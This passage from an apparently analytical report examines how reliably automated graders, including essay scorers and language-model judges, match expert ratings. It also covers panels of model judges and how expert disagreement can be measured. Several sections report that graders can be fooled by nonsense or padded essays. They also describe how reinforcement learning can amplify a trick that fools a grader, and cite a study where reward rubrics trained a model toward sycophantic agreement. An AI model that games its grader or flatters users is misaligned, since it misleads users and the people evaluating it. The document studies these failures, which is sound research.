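| 7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The machines' apparent lead of 0.06 to 0.09 shrinks to almost nothing, so the typical machine is about level with one human marker on these sets. Some of Perelman's comparisons favour the humans. He points out that two markers gave exactly the same score to 64% of the essays in set 1, while the best machine matched the resolved score on 47%. But each marker chose from six scores, while the resolved score had eleven possible values, from 2 to 12.

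Perelman also objects that Shermis and Hamner reported no significance tests, although comparing nine machines on five measures gave many chances for a good result by luck. In 2013, the press quoted Shermis as saying he had run none because the major vendors had made this a condition. He still presented the competition's results again in a 2014 journal article. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a critical report on machine marking for Australia's national school tests, says that in a 2016 analysis, Bennett, who held a research chair at ETS, and Zhang also rejected the claim that the machines matched human reliability.

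Researchers still use the competition's essays as a benchmark, called ASAP. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) calculates what a system could achieve on them when the target is the average or sum of two marks. The highest attainable QWK is about √ρ₂, where ρ₂ is the reliability of the two-mark average, and a system with as much error as one human marker would reach √(ρρ₂). The paper compares these limits with the results of BERT, a 2018 language model that Uto trained on the human marks, and of stronger systems from other papers. It does the same for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, in which pairs of markers from a pool of 26 scored six traits such as grammar and cohesion.

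| Average QWK | ASAP essays | ELLIPSE essays |
|---|---|---|
| Two human markers with each other | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| System with one human's error | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Stronger published system | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Highest attainable | 0.93 | 0.82 |

On both benchmarks, BERT matches or exceeds the agreement between two humans but is not quite as good as one human. As Perelman had argued, matching the agreement between two humans is too easy a test when the target combines two marks. The stronger systems pass the fairer test of matching one human. Based on the reported correlations, the ELLIPSE system has an equivalent panel size of roughly 3.4, compared with about 1 for BERT. These estimates are loose because the stronger systems used somewhat different targets or test essays from Uto's.

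On the ASAP essays, the stronger system beats the one-human standard on five of the eight questions. It falls short on the argumentative essay and the two questions about literature. These are also the three sets where human agreement exceeded the typical machine's QWK in 2012. The largest shortfall is on the argumentative essay, where the system's QWK is 0.75, compared with 0.86 for a system with one human's error.

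Uto warns that the real ceilings may be lower if markers share biases. But a shared bias that a learned grader can pick up from the text, such as a preference for long essays, will raise its QWK.

### Length, rare words and nonsense

A proxy can correlate well with human marks even if it measures nothing that the markers value. Suppose experts don't care about length, but better students happen to write more, so that word count correlates with the consensus score at 0.70. If the correlation between experts, ρ, is 0.4, a program that only counts words would correlate with a single expert at 0.70 × 0.63 = 0.44. That is higher than ρ, and the program's equivalent panel size is 1.4. If students learn that longer essays score higher and all pad theirs to the limit, word count will no longer distinguish better students from weaker ones.

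A grader can therefore agree with human raters on ordinary essays while measuring something other than writing quality. Perelman compares proxies to the books in somebody's house. A large library suggests that the owner is well read, but an interior decorator may have bought the books for show.

In 2014, Perelman and three students wrote a program to separate the proxies from the quality they stand for. The program, called the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL), generates meaningless essays from one to three key words. One begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Perelman reports that such essays received high scores from all four scoring systems the team could access.

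Perelman submitted 38 generated essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater marked them from 1 to 6. Every essay received at least a 4, and 16 received a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. He reached that length by generating two essays from the same key words and shuffling their paragraphs together. Shermis himself reported the opposite failure in early systems, which gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

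ETS researchers responded in 2018 with software that flags BABEL essays. According to Perelman, a newer version of e-rater still gave many of the flagged essays high scores, and about three-quarters of one set of 20,000 received a 5. He considers the flag irrelevant because no candidate could run the generator during an exam, but candidates could memorise rare words and practise padding. An earlier ETS experiment found that substituting longer, rarer words raised scores only modestly, but it changed just 5% of the words in each essay.

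E-rater gave high marks to nonsense essays, so it didn't require an essay to mean anything. Ordinary candidates rarely write nonsense, however, and a 2012 ETS study that Perelman cites is better evidence of how often e-rater misjudged them. On one of the GRE's two essays, e-rater scored candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The ETS researchers suggested that some candidates had memorised long passages in coaching schools. A human marker may notice that such a passage is slightly off the topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure. E-rater also gave African American candidates lower scores than human markers did. Perelman suggests that it detects non-standard verb forms much more reliably than the mistakes with articles that Mandarin speakers often make.

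Errors like these barely affect overall agreement. If a machine scored a tenth of candidates 0.6 standard deviations too high, regardless of how well they wrote, a correlation of 0.80 with human marks would fall only to 0.79. To find such an error, a testing company has to compare machine and human scores group by group, and it can find the error only in groups it has thought to check.

Testing programmes often use a machine as one of two markers, which removes part of the error. Xiao (*New Publication*, 2026), summarising a study with Patz and Wilson, reports that the main source of error in such mixed scoring is systematic bias, not random inconsistency in the machine. Adding a machine improved reliability most when its bias was opposite to the human's, so that the two cancelled. If the human marker has no bias for or against a group, averaging the two scores only halves the machine's bias,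 from 0.6 standard deviations to 0.3 in the GRE example. If both markers overrate long essays, candidates have the same reason to pad their essays after averaging as before.

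## Experiments comparing language-model graders with experts

Developers fitted essay-scoring systems to human marks. A prompted language model gets few such marks or none, so the argument that experts' errors cancel during training doesn't apply to it. It was trained on a great deal of other human writing, including criticism, so it may still come close to the consensus score, but this has to be tested task by task. Most published comparisons between language models and experts use prompted models, so they are weak evidence of how good a trained grader could be.

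### Prompted models and individual raters

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The experts answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions, and each question covered 50 of the conversations. The median weighted kappa between two experts was 0.58 across the 21 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with a few examples, reached a median of 0.60. Kumar and colleagues conclude that language models approach the reliability of experts.

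The two medians are based on different standards, however. The researchers compared the experts with each other one to one, but compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which contains less personal error than any one expert's rating. If we treat kappa as a correlation and the median rating as an average, a fourth expert of the same kind would agree with the median rating at about 0.68. Gemini's 0.60 would correspond to about 0.51 with a single expert, for an equivalent panel size of 0.6. The panel size may be nearer 0.7, because a median of three cancels slightly less error than an average does. This is a rough calculation from medians over very different questions, but it puts the model below a single expert.

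The model's agreement with the experts tended to be higher on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between the two was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for crowdworkers. Experts agreed well (0.77) on whether a reply gave practical advice, which a reader can see in the words, but poorly (0.29) on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings.

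Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, report a better result for the model, though their human raters were annotators rather than experts in a demanding field. Their judge, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, rated from 0 to 2 how well each computer-generated image matched a written explanation of its subject. Four annotators rated 168 of the images in the same way. The average weighted kappa between two annotators was 0.53, and the judge's kappa with each annotator was between 0.53 and 0.58.

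If we again treat kappa as a correlation, ρ is 0.531 and the average r is 0.556. This gives R = 0.556²/0.531 = 0.58 and an equivalent panel size of about 1.2 annotators. With only 168 images, the equivalent panel size could also be slightly below one.

Xu and colleagues also compared the judge with the annotators' majority label and found a kappa of 0.73, higher than for any pair of humans. But a majority label is easier to match than one person's label, as were the combined marks in the 2012 essay-scoring competition. By the averaging formula, an annotator who agrees with single colleagues at 0.53 would agree with the average of four others at 0.66. About two-thirds of the judge's apparent lead of 0.20 therefore comes from comparing it with the majority label instead of with individual annotators.

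Another of their comparisons is fairer. Each annotator's scores correlated with the average of the other three annotators' scores at between 0.59 and 0.66, while the judge's scores correlated with the average of all four at 0.70. With an average of only three annotators, the judge's correlation would have been about 0.68, still higher than any annotator's. However, Xu and colleagues chose the images so that each of the judge's three scores appeared equally often. Correlations depend on how widely the scores are spread, so the judge's lead might be larger or smaller on a random sample of images.

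### Adding experts' labels

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a judge built with more input from experts. Their company, Forum AI, builds such judges commercially. It interviews senior experts about how they reason, turns the interviews into written standards, and has other experts label examples by those standards. It then revises the judge until the judge's labels match the experts' or stop improving. The revisions apparently change the judge's instructions and code but not the underlying model's weights, so the judge is between a prompted grader and a trained one.

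The first application was news reporting by chatbots. Two experts sorted about 150 cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and informal. Their agreement was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. A senior expert settled their disagreements, and the language-model judge's F1 against the final labels was 0.81. The experts also decided whether each of about 160 answers was politically neutral. Their alpha was 0.72, and the judge's F1 was 0.86. Since F1 doesn't correct for chance, we can't tell from either pair of numbers whether the judge is better or worse than one expert.

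Goldfarb and colleagues also tested how much the experts' contribution mattered by asking two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rubrics for source quality. The agents saw example questions, answers and citations but no expert labels. Agreement with the experts about which sources were bad had a kappa of 0.79 for the calibrated judge, 0.03 for Claude Code's system and 0.30 for Codex's.

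That gap is large, but part of it must come from how the experts defined a bad source. They counted commercial, informal and state-controlled sources as bad, as well as sources writing outside their core competence, and the agents had to guess these standards. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of seeing labels from the benefit of reading a definition. The calibrated judge also did much worse on whole answers than on single sources. Its scores for the sourcing of an answer correlated with the experts' at 0.37, which was still more than twice the correlation for either agent's system.

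The Qwen grader of philosophical critiques is a clearer example of training, because fine-tuning changed the model's weights. But one philosopher supplied nearly all its marks, so we don't know how much of its improvement would remain if a different philosopher marked the test critiques.

### Faults that agreement doesn't reveal

A grader can agree well with people overall and still misjudge the one comparison its user cares about. Xu and colleagues studied which kind of text helps an image generator most. On 40 new subjects, their judge scored images made from the benchmark's reference description 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own reasoning. Two annotators put the difference at only 0.03 points. The judge checked images against the same description that the generator had received, so it may have rewarded literal matches more than the annotators did.

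The earlier test on 168 images had not shown this bias, but it included only 21 images of each kind and could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points. Xu and colleagues withdrew the claim that the reference description works better. Their second experiment detected the bias because the annotators rated all four kinds of image for each subject, so differences in the annotators' severity and the subjects' difficulty cancelled out.

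In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), agreement between models gives a false impression of reliability. Raters read 90 astronomy research questions and abstracts of papers published after the cutoff date for writing the questions. They decided whether the later papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it without answering it, or ignored it. The kappa between the human raters, one non-expert and a professional annotation team, was 0.17. Agreement between five language models and the professional team ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, but the two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other at 0.60.

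A developer who measured reliability by comparing the two newest models would have gotten a figure about three times too high. Mao attributes the low human agreement mainly to the categories, which left raters to decide for themselves when a question was substantially answered. Perhaps the models resolved that ambiguity the same way because they had similar training.

Equivalent panel size is not informative for data like these, because the formula requires a population of raters with a meaningful consensus, and the two raters here hardly agree. GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement with the professional team, at 0.26. With that figure and ρ = 0.17, the model appears equivalent to about three experts, but including its agreement of 0.10 with the non-expert lowers the estimate to about one.

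GPT-4.1 was also highly self-consistent. When Mao reran it with the same prompt, its labels agreed with the original ones at 0.95 and 0.91. Agreement fell to 0.57 when Mao replaced the category names with neutral codes and kept the definitions, so the labels had depended partly on the wording of the names. When Mao gave the model papers retrieved for a different question, it still classified the later literature as having engaged with the question in 18 of 90 cases, compared with 67 with the right papers.

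Some models use only part of the scale. Mao's raters also judged whether each question's underlying premise still held, and GPT-4 Turbo chose "still plausible" 87 times out of 90 and never rated a premise as refuted or weakened. On the main question, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had the highest agreement of any two raters, at 0.71, but both almost never chose "answered", and two models that share a cautious default will often agree whatever text they are given.

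In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) altered the internal workings of an Italian language model and needed raters to classify whether its false answers had improved. One of their first two raters was a language model, which used three of the five available labels over fifty judgements. They noticed the problem and replaced this rater. Of the two humans in the final version, one used four labels and the other used all five.

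Replacing the model with a second person raised the kappa on the five-label scale from 0.42 to 0.54, although another passage of the paper gives 0.45. On the simpler question of whether an answer was now correct, the kappa fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The model agreed with the first human at least as well as the second person did on correctness, but less well on the five labels. With so few items, either difference could be due to chance, but the two unused labels would have been worth investigating even if the kappa had been excellent. Mao recommends that researchers publish how often a judge used each label and treat a run as failed if the judge gave nearly every item the same label.

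### Panels of model judges

A developer might try to cancel faults like these by averaging the grades of several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compares the majority vote of the nine judges described earlier with the best single judge on three datasets. The judges came from seven model families, so the panel was already fairly diverse, but their correlated errors made them worth 2.18 independent judges. On the first dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best judge 71.8%. The best judge was more accurate on the other two, at 84.2% against the panel's 77.7% and 91.2% against 88.7%.

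If the judges had erred independently, their majority vote on the first dataset should have been right about 94% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and that figure, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

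The paper estimates that human panels contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same datasets, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours the humans, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said, so any mistakes they shared counted as correct.

Panels sometimes beat all their members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. By the same formula, they were worth only about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel did better than every one of them. This is compatible with the earlier result because whether a majority vote beats the best judge depends on how unequal the judges are as well as on how far their errors correlate. If one judge is much better than the rest, the panel can easily do worse than that judge alone, because the others can outvote it. In *SynthAVE*,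 errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The open-weight models in the table, which anyone can download, are small.

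| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation between errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

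The panel with the fewest effective judges was the most accurate, so the effective number of judges alone is a poor guide to choosing a panel. But the three models from different companies gained little from voting. Three independent judges who were each 92% accurate would reach 98% by majority vote, while these three reached 93.3%. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

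Using frontier models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. It was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel of eleven had the most accurate majority vote, at 71.3%. This suggests that adding weaker judges helps when the stronger ones aren't very accurate.

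Shared errors can also make an experiment look more conclusive than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* resampled experiments in which ten judges compared two systems on 100 questions. For one set of questions, treating the 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of the resampled experiments. Counting each question once reduced this to 52%.

### Choosing and rewarding text by its score

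All these studies measure agreement on texts or images that were not selected for their scores. Developers, however, often use a grader to pick the best of many drafts or to supply the reward in training. The highest-scoring items matter most in these uses, but they make up a small part of any agreement test.

Selection works well if the grader's scores and the consensus scores are jointly normal. The example grader, which is worth 2.5 experts, correlates with the consensus score at 0.79. If it scores a piece z standard deviations above the average, the piece's consensus score is on average 0.79z standard deviations above the average. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If we take quality to be the consensus score, picking the piece the grader scores highest out of 100 therefore gains 0.79 × 2.51, or about 2.0 standard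 deviations of quality. Using a single expert with a correlation of 0.63 would gain about 1.6.

On this assumption, the grader keeps its lead however many pieces there are. But a joint normal distribution doesn't account for rare pieces that the grader misjudges completely. Suppose one piece in a thousand contains a trick that always gets it the grader's top score but doesn't fool experts, and its quality is one standard deviation below average. The table shows the average gain from picking the highest-scoring piece.

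| Pieces to choose from | Expert's choice | Grader's choice, no trick | Chance that a piece has the trick | Grader's choice, with trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 63% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 3.0 | over 99.9% | −1.0 |

The flawed grader is still slightly better than the expert with 100 pieces, but much worse with 1,000. With 10,000, its choice is worse than a piece picked at random. The developer wanted a grader because nobody would ask an expert to read 10,000 pieces.

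An ordinary agreement test would probably miss the flaw. A sample of 168 pieces, the size of the image study, has about a 15% chance of containing a piece with the trick, and one bad score among 168 wouldn't lower the correlation much. The grader's equivalent panel size would be accurate for ordinary pieces but wouldn't help predict what happens when the grader chooses among thousands.

Reinforcement learning can put much more pressure on a grader than choosing among answers by score does. If a model in training finds a trick that fools the grader even once, the reward makes that trick more common in its later answers, even if it was rare at first. The older essay scorers had flaws of this kind, which only came to light when a program strung together rare words.

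Even a modest flaw can eliminate a grader's advantage over a single expert. The hypothetical grader described earlier judged quality as the panel did but gave polished prose twice the panel's undeserved bonus. It was worth 13.5 experts as a predictor of the panel. If it picks its favourite of 100 pieces, and everything is normally distributed, that piece is on average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in true quality but 2.2 above it in polish. A single expert's favourite would have the same quality with half as much extra polish. An unlimited panel's choice would be 1.8 above the mean in both.

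Mild optimization pressure can be harmless. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. In one experiment, a model received the scoring criteria for the end of a conversation, when the user's task is finished and chatbots tend to produce empty pleasantries. Human raters preferred the resulting replies to the same model's ordinary ones in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties, so the criteria evidently rewarded something people wanted. But the model was following written criteria rather than learning from a grader's scores, so it had little opportunity to find the grader's mistakes.

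Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a judge in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. From 3,602 values that language models had expressed in real conversations, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, which all sound reasonable to reward.

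The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning. Some of the judge's rubrics emphasised one of the selected values, and each had a counterpart that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common with the rubrics that emphasised a value than with those that suppressed it. The agreeableness of the answers, scored from 0 to 6, rose by 0.17.

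Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy with a grader they had validated separately. It matched the majority verdict of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples, after the raters had discussed their disagreements. On another 99 examples, it matched the agreed verdicts of five experts 93% of the time.

The effect of training was small, and the researchers had looked for values that would produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. The experiment makes it plausible that a well-meant criterion can teach a model to flatter. But because it compares two kinds of rubric after a fixed amount of training, it doesn't show how much more training it would take before the answers a grader prefers are worse than those an expert prefers, or whether a grader fitted to expert marks would stay reliable through more training than a prompted one.

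A grader trained on human choices could acquire the same fault from its data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. In one, Chatbot Arena, ordinary users vote for the answer they prefer. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the preferred answer was the more validating one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less validating one. In Community Alignment, which draws its annotators from five countries, the difference was −2.3 points. A grader trained on the Chatbot Arena votes would probably score flattering answers slightly higher. This might hardly affect its agreement with those voters, but a model trained to maximize the grader's scores could raise them by flattering the user in every answer.

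To find such a fault, a developer needs people to mark what the trained model writes. The original agreement test isn't enough, because its texts were written before the training, when flattery was no more common than usual. The new markers should not be the people whose votes trained the grader, because if those voters like flattery, they would approve of it in the trained model's writing too.

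## Rating data and surveys: what expert disagreement consists of

Imagine two schools of philosophers marking a pair of rival essays. School A gives the first essay an 8 and the second a 3, while school B gives the first a 3 and the second an 8. If 60% of a large panel belongs to school A, the first essay averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6 and the second averages 5. If 40% belongs to school A, the averages are 5 and 6, so the ranking reverses.

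Averaging can remove almost all the noise from either panel's marks. If each expert's mark also contains a personal error with a standard deviation of 2, the average of 400 marks has a standard error of about 0.1. Each panel would reproduce its own ranking nearly every time, and a grader trained on its marks would learn that ranking. But the ranking depends on whom the organisers recruited, and neither school thinks the essays deserve a 6 and a 5.

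Recruiting experts at random only partly helps. If 60% of the profession belongs to school A and the rest to school B, a random panel of ten will have a school B majority about 17% of the time and an even split 20% of the time. A large random panel will rarely get the profession's ranking wrong, but that ranking would change if enough members of school A retired.

If the experts had disagreed only because of temporary lapses, averaging their ratings would have solved the problem. But a panel's average looks the same when experts disagree for other reasons, so we need other data to tell the two cases apart.

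### Separating the parts

The most direct method is to have every expert mark every item, then mark some of the items again without seeing the first marks. Severity shows up in the experts' averages over the same items. Correlations ignore severity, so they can separate the rest. Two experts' scores have only the consensus score in common, while one expert's first and second markings also share that expert's rater pattern. Hence

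share of the consensus score = correlation between experts (ρ)

share of rater pattern = experts' correlation with themselves − ρ

share of occasion noise = 1 − experts' correlation with themselves

If experts' marks correlate at 0.4 with each other's and at 0.7 with their own when they mark the same work again, then 40% of the variance in marks is shared between experts, 30% comes from consistent differences between them, and 30% comes from each expert's inconsistency. The interval between the two markings matters, because an expert may remember the first mark after a day and may have changed their mind after several years.

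In simulations reported in *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark found that small numbers of raters were the main source of bias and imprecision in their estimates. Researchers are tempted to use fewer experts because the work adds up quickly. Ten experts who mark 100 essays twice have to produce 2,000 marks. Researchers could avoid most of the bias and imprecision, while limiting the work, by using more raters and planning in advance which rater will skip which items.

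Their paper also deals with items that come in groups, such as drawings by pupils from different classes. Essays can be grouped by question in the same way. Experts may agree that the essays on free will are better than those on personal identity but disagree about which essay on free will is best. A single coefficient for all the essays would hide this disagreement.

Even without repeat marking, the lens model from the studies of clinicians can help to explain why two experts disagree. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, give a version for the agreement between two people:

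agreement ≈ G × Rₛ₁ × Rₛ₂

Here Rₛ₁ and Rₛ₂ are the two people's consistency, and G now compares their weightings with each other. If two experts use identical weightings (G = 1) but each has an Rₛ of 0.75, their agreement will be only 0.56. If their agreement is 0.30 instead, G is about 0.53, and much of their disagreement comes from different standards. The formula treats anything the cues leave out as inconsistency, so it works best when the researcher has measured what the experts actually look at.

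Asking the experts to explain their disagreement is cheaper but less dependable. In a 1978 study by Doherty and Roose at an American university, faculty volunteers assigned salaries to profiles of their colleagues, and 40 of them also stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all 40, weights fitted to their judgments predicted their other salary assignments better than the weights they had stated. However, people can recognise their own weights. In another study, 11 accounting students who had rated 160 job offers tried to pick their own weights from a list of 40 students' weights. Seven succeeded, while guessing would have produced fewer than one success on average. A rater pattern can evidently be stable and personal even if the rater can't describe it.

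### Marks in philosophy and other examinations

The best direct measurement of agreement on philosophical writing seems to come from France in the 1930s. Laugier and Weinberg took 100 scripts in each of six subjects from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving examination, and had several teachers mark them independently. They used the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate how many markers' scores they would need to average for a reliability of 0.99. *Docimologie critique* (Leclercq, Nicaise and Demeuse, 2004) reproduces their results. The third column of the table gives the single-rater reliability, found by reversing the calculation.

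| Subject | Markers needed for a reliability of 0.99 | Implied single-rater reliability | Scripts on which markers disagreed about passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy essay | 127 | 0.44 | 81% |
| French composition | 78 | 0.56 | 70% |
| English | 28 | 0.78 | 47% |
| Latin translation | 19 | 0.84 | 50% |
| Physics | 16 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Mathematics | 13 | 0.88 | 36% |

Philosophy had the lowest agreement, although the average of six markers would still have had a reliability of 0.82. The percentages in the last column also depend on the markers' severity and on how many scripts were close to the pass mark. Leclercq and colleagues say that six teachers marked each script, while other accounts say five.

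We can't tell from these figures whether the philosophy teachers applied a common standard erratically or belonged to rival schools of thought about marking, because the formula gives the same answer in both cases. The average of 127 teachers' marks would be very precise either way, but if they belonged to rival schools, it would estimate a compromise between their standards rather than the mark each script deserved by a common one.

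Leclercq and colleagues describe a 1935 study by Hartog and Rhodes that measured how far markers agree with themselves. Fourteen historians re-marked 15 scripts after 12 to 19 months, with all traces of the first marking removed. In 92 of the 210 cases, the historian changed the verdict on whether the candidate should pass. Deciding by coin toss would have changed about 105 verdicts, so either most of the scripts were borderline or these historians were very inconsistent.

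The other experiment compared how well a marker agreed with himself and with his colleagues. The Académie de Grenoble's *Second ou avant dernier ?*, a compilation of marking experiments, reports that a professor of physiology re-marked 37 scripts after three and a half years. His two sets of marks correlated at 0.58 with each other, and his marks correlated at 0.59 and 0.56 with those of two colleagues. By the formulas above, rater pattern accounted for almost none of the variance and occasion noise for 42%. But with only 37 scripts, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, so the true share of rater pattern could easily be 20%.

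The experimenters also asked a young woman who had passed the baccalauréat but knew nothing about the topic to mark the physiology scripts. Her marks correlated with the professors' at 0.51. Much of what the professors agreed on may therefore have been visible to someone who couldn't judge the physiology.

A marker's severity can matter a great deal when only one person marks each script. Académie de Grenoble also describes two experienced professors who independently marked 166 history scripts from the agrégation, a competitive examination for teachers. One professor's average mark out of 20 was nearly two points higher than the other's. One of them would have failed half of the candidates whom the other would have passed.

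Differences in markers' severity hardly mattered in a more recent study, *La loterie des notes au bac* (Suchaut, 2008), in which 66 teachers marked baccalauréat scripts in economics and social science out of 20. Thirty-four of them marked three scripts, and the other 32, in another region, marked three different ones. One script received marks from 5 to 16. The table shows variance shares calculated for this report from Suchaut's results.

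| Source of variance | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scripts | 42% | 62% |
| Severity | 0% | 7% |
| Rater pattern and occasion noise together | 58% | 31% |

The shares in the first row are very rough, since each group had only three scripts and Suchaut had chosen one of them because it was good. The low figures for severity are more informative because they come from dozens of teachers. Suchaut found no significant differences in severity in either group, though the result for the second is borderline.

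In the first group, teachers who gave the second script a low mark tended to give the third a high one. One teacher gave them 5 and 17, while another gave them 14 and 9. We would see this pattern if the teachers were split into two camps that valued different things. But the correlation was only −0.30, which could be due to chance with 34 teachers, and three scripts are too few to show whether the same teachers would agree with each other on other scripts. Each teacher also marked each script only once, and might not have given the same low marks on another day.

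### Noise audits and peer review

Outside education, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein brought these methods to a wide audience in their 2021 book *Noise*. They recommend that organisations run a "noise audit", in which many professionals independently judge the same cases. A review on Econlib quotes their finding that 828 executives typically expected expert judgments to differ by 10%. At an insurance company they audited, the median difference between two underwriters' premiums for the same risk was 55%.

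The book also reanalyses a study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced 16 hypothetical offenders. For a given offender, sentences had a standard deviation of 3.4 years around an average of 7.0 years. Differences in the judges' overall severity contributed a standard deviation of 2.4 years, and differences in how they ranked the offenders contributed another 2.4. Variances add, so each source accounted for half of the variance. Kahneman and colleagues call the differences in ranking pattern noise, and argue that it is often the largest component and that most of it is stable. In this study, however, each judge saw each case only once, so the half attributed to pattern noise also includes occasion noise.

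Doherty and colleagues object to calling the stable part noise. Their tradition calls it the judge's "judgment policy", which reflects goals, values, training and experience, and policies often differ because of honest differences of opinion. Both sides accept the same measurements. Why underwriters differ hardly matters to an insurance company that wants one price for one risk, but the reason matters a lot on a contested question, where the stable differences may be what the experts are arguing about.

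Peer review is closer to the marking of philosophical arguments, since reviewers assess original reasoning without an answer key. In 2010, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel combined 48 studies of journal peer review and found an average reliability of 0.34, lower than that of the French philosophy markers. The figure may be low partly because researchers submit papers they think are good, and a narrow range of quality lowers correlations.

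In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees assess the same 166 papers independently. The committees made different decisions on about a quarter of them. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence used the same data to estimate that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, after adjusting for how severely each reviewer scored. No reviewer assessed a paper twice, so "subjective" here includes both a reviewer's lasting views about what makes a good paper and one-off effects such as a hasty reading.

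### Testing for a single answer key

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) offers a way to test whether people divide into schools of thought. It deals with anthropological fieldwork, where a researcher asks several members of a community about their beliefs, such as which illnesses are contagious, without knowing the locally correct answers. The method, cultural consensus analysis, checks whether one shared answer key could have produced everyone's answers. If so, it also estimates how well each person knows the key.

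The basic model makes three assumptions: the same key applies to everyone, people answer independently given that key, and each person's competence is the same for every question. Person i knows an answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses among L options. Two people give the same answer whenever both know it, which happens with probability DᵢDⱼ. In all other cases, at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L. Their overall rate of matching answers, M, is therefore

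M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

which rearranges to

DᵢDⱼ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1)

For example, if two people give the same answer to 82% of yes-or-no questions, the product of the shares of answers they know is 0.64. If they are equally competent, each knows 80% of the answers and, by guessing the rest, gets 90% right overall.

If the group shares one answer key, all its agreement comes from these products. With enough people, the researcher can use factor analysis, which explains many correlations with a few underlying variables, to check whether a single factor can explain the agreement. By the usual rule, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second, and nobody should have negative competence. When the data are scores instead of answers, the researcher analyses the correlations between raters in the same way.

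The test easily detects schools that rank essays in opposite orders, because half of the raters will have negative competence on the first factor. But it can miss schools that agree on a good deal. Suppose a large panel is split evenly between two schools, and experts correlate at 0.5 within a school and at 0.3 between schools. The first factor is then (0.5 + 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 4 times the size of the second, so the panel passes. The average correlation between its members is about 0.4, the same as in a united panel with a single-rater reliability of 0.4.

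Cultural consensus analysis can also fail to detect a small minority view. Suppose that, in a panel of ten, eight experts' marks correlate with each other at 0.5, the other two experts' marks also correlate at 0.5, and the two groups' marks are uncorrelated. The first factor is again four times the size of the second, and the analysis gives the two dissenters a competence of zero. They may be incompetent, or they may hold a theory that the other eight reject. Neither cultural consensus analysis nor the Dawid–Skene method can distinguish between these cases.

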